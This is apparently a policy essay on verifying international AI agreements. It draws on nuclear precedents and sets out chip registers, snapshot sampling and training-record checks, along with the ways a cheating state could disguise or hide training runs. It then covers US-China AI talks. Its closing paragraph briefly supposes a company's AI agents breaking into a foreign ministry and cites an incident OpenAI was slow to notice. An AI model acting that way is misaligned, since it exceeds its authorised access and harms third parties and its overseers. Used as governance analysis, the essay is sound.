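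Inspectors would have to discover an AI training run before it finishes, which gives them 90 days for a 90-day run. Once the run has finished, the owner can copy the weights anywhere, whereas an inspector who finds a secret stock of plutonium can still demand that the owner give it up.

Panda and McKeon also explain why imperfect inspection is useful. When the stakes are very high, governments cannot ignore the worst case, and uncertainty about a rival can push them into costly preparations. American planners, for example, never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. Inspectors who rule out the worst possibilities can make such preparations less attractive, even if they miss smaller violations.

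### What an inspector could check

Researchers have proposed many methods for checking an AI agreement. The main ones are in the table.

| What inspectors would use | What it could establish | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centres are and how hard they run | What the machines are doing; small or disguised sites |
| A register of chips, with spot checks | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Smuggled chips and secret domestic production |
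| Monitors on chips or network cables | How much computing takes place, and whether thousands of chips are working together | Machines without monitors; successful tampering |
| Training records that inspectors partly rerun | Whether a declared run was what the developer said | Runs that nobody declared; the discovery of a better method |
| Evaluators inside companies | Plans, unreleased models and safety results | Government laboratories and whatever staff conceal |
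| Whistleblowers and spies | Some projects that nobody declared | A small project with loyal staff |

A register of chips could be nearly complete and still leave a dangerous gap. If a country has two million AI chips and the register is wrong by 2 per cent, inspectors cannot account for 40,000 of them. On the earlier assumptions, those chips could carry out 10²⁶ operations in just over three months. The IAEA has the same difficulty with plutonium at large reprocessing plants.

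Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 a way to check what registered chips have been doing. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on, and developers would keep a record of each large training run. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips to see whether the snapshots matched the records. If a cheater has used a fraction *f* of the chips for a secret run and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

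1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the secret training run used 1 per cent of the country's chips, a random sample of 300 would expose it about 95 per cent of the time. If it used 0.1 per cent, the sample would have to be about 3,000. These figures hold whether the country has 100,000 chips or several million, so sampling takes much less work than checking every chip. But sampling will miss any chip that nobody registered, and the cheater may have found a way to alter the snapshots.

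Inspectors could also repeat a randomly chosen stretch of a training record on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether it produces the same weights. A match would show that the record was genuine, without inspectors having to watch the whole run. The model and its data are commercially valuable, so the computer would have to report the result without revealing anything else. The developer's chips may also round numbers slightly differently from the trusted computer, so inspectors would have to allow for small differences, and a cheater could try to hide changes within that margin.

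Telling training from ordinary use is harder. When a model first learns from text, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, and network monitors could detect the pattern. In later rounds of training, much of the work is generating answers, as it is when the model serves customers. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in 39 days if it did nothing else. If it used only a tenth of the chips and disguised the training as work for customers, it would take about 13 months. By then the model might no longer be near the frontier.

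In a 2023 study of nuclear verification, Mauricio Baker argues that, with enough preparation, checking AI projects that use thousands of specialised chips would be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed. The preparation has to include secure ways to inspect hardware without exposing its owner's secrets. Baker also wants governments to start with an incomplete system that they can quickly strengthen if the political will appears, much as the IAEA gained powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

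In 2025, Baker and colleagues at RAND proposed combining six largely independent approaches to verification, ranging from security features inside chips to protection for whistleblowers. Combining methods helps even if each is weak. If inspections catch 50 per cent of violations, spies 40 per cent and whistleblowers 30 per cent, and their failures are independent, a violation escapes all three 21 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7). The failures may coincide, however, since a government that takes care to hide a data centre will also choose its staff carefully. Baker and his colleagues acknowledge that most of the necessary technology does not yet exist or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

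Their case is convincing for an agreement on very large projects among countries that have declared most of their chips. But no version of that agreement would provide a way to detect a researcher's idea for training an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power.

### Evaluators inside companies

Governments might not have to wait for new hardware. Another AI Frontiers article, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Auditors on site could read training plans, question engineers and test models before release. They could also notice a new method, which no chip monitor can detect.

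American companies have taken a step in this direction. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. So far both companies have given outside reviewers only a partial view, and embedded evaluators should see more.

Evaluators invited by a company cannot reassure a foreign government. Beijing would have to trust people chosen by an American company, who could examine only what the company showed them and would have no access to government laboratories. A treaty could let each country choose its own auditors, but auditors who read the training code would learn how the other side trains its models and keep that knowledge after the inspection. The inspectors at Votkinsk posed less of this risk because they stayed outside the factory and measured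 canisters.

Each country might accept auditors from a third country, or auditors who could report only the answers to a few agreed questions. Either arrangement would take a long time to negotiate and practise, so Panda and McKeon urge experts to do the technical work even while an agreement looks unlikely. They also propose an exchange between verification experts.

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States would not ratify it because it doubted that seismographs could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. In August and September 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The results helped negotiators agree on inspection rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990. Panda and McKeon nonetheless judge that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more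 than technology has, and they expect the same for AI.

### The plan to own the atom

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by a group of American advisers in early 1946, concluded that inspection alone could never control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the group, and Robert Oppenheimer did much of the thinking. Dean Acheson, a State Department official, oversaw their work.

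The advisers doubted that inspectors policing national plants could keep up with the engineers who ran them, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and operate every dangerous plant. Countries could keep safer activities, such as small research reactors. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge intentions.

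The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once, have plants of their own, and have time to respond before it could build bombs.

Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan, took it to the United Nations in June 1946 and added two conditions. Violators would face punishment that no country could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of all existing bombs within three months. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk, since Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its programme while the Americans stayed armed, and Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what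 the Soviet Union was doing.

The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. In December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted.

Better tactics might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin already had a bomb programme under way, and he ran a closed country that would probably not have welcomed foreign inspectors looking for uranium. In their 2021 history of the plan, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe find that radical proposals can win broad support when a technology looks dangerous enough, but that this support can be tenuous and cynical. They also find that secrecy may have harmed the effort, and that scientists need political skill as well as expertise to influence such decisions.

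### What an AI authority would own

Some proposals for AI go nearly as far. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Belfield's paper includes a milder version, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models in a joint public-private project.

| What the 1946 authority would have controlled | Nearest AI equivalent | Main difference |
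|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | Factories that make advanced chips | There are fewer of them, but some also make chips for phones and cars |
| Enrichment and plutonium plants | The largest data centres | They also serve ordinary customers |
| Research on bombs | Model weights and training methods | People can copy the weights and remember the methods |
| "Denatured" fuel for national reactors | Restricted models for public use | Further training can remove the restrictions |

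Exclusive ownership would make violations easier to define, as in the 1946 proposal for atomic energy. If only an international authority could train models above a certain size, any other training run of that size would be a violation, whether it was for medicine or war. But companies would still need large data centres to serve their customers. The authority would have to own those too, or inspect them for secret training, which ownership was supposed to make unnecessary.

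The 1946 plan also relied too heavily on "denaturing" fissile material, which meant mixing in other isotopes in the hope that countries could use it in reactors but not in bombs. Scientists soon cautioned that this would give only partial protection, and in 1962 the United States exploded a bomb made with plutonium it classed as reactor-grade. Any AI authority that distributed restricted models should likewise expect the restrictions to give less protection than intended.

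Spreading the sites among countries would protect the authority less than it would have in 1946. A government that seized a plutonium plant would still have to build bombs, but one that seized a data centre with a working model inside could start using the model the same day. The authority could encrypt the weights and divide the keys among several countries, although the weights have to be readable somewhere in the machine while the model runs.

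International ownership would also cost more for AGI than it would have for nuclear weapons. Truman could offer to hand the world's only bomb plants to an international authority because his government owned them. An AI authority would have to buy data centres and companies from private shareholders, or compensate them for a ban.

Smaller experiments in shared ownership have had mixed results. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have jointly owned the enrichment company Urenco since the 1970s, which helped assure them that none was building a bomb. But A. Q. Khan stole Urenco's centrifuge designs for Pakistan's nuclear programme while working for one of the company's Dutch subcontractors. The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which countries can buy if their usual supplier cuts them off. A similar reserve of computing power would be far easier to set up than a world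 monopoly, and could make a chip agreement more attractive to countries that fear suddenly losing access.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but neither has yet offered to limit it. They held their first dialogue in September 2026 during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Lifeng, China's vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, led the talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

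Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly the same except that the White House uses "super intelligence" instead of AI. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. Sharing test methods is useful, but it does not give either country access to the other's models.

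Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the Biden–Xi understanding of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

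Bessent's two phrases also describe different commitments. An officer who hastily approves a machine's list of targets is involved in the decision. Neither phrase makes clear whether a single drone strike counts as a major action. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

For now, an inspector would have no limit on AI development to enforce. After Shenzhen, Trump spoke of "moderate regulations" and "joint guardrails" with Xi, but also said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese government advisory committee on AI, has argued against restrictions that hold back development. He would limit only systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости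 замедлять развитие ИИ*. Some American politicians want much stricter limits, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who has called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence.

The dispute over chips continues alongside the talks. Washington announced its rule on rented computing power three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing threatened to retaliate. UDN reported that officials had scheduled another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that the US government warned American companies at the start of December about growing risks in China, and that Beijing called the warning a smear. Trump and Xi expected to meet again later that month in Miami.

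The incident channel is the most practical result so far, because neither side has to accept inspectors or give anything up. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A similar link could help if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese ministry and Beijing took it for an attack. Its value would depend on how soon Washington learned what had happened, and in the Medicare case even OpenAI was slow to notice.
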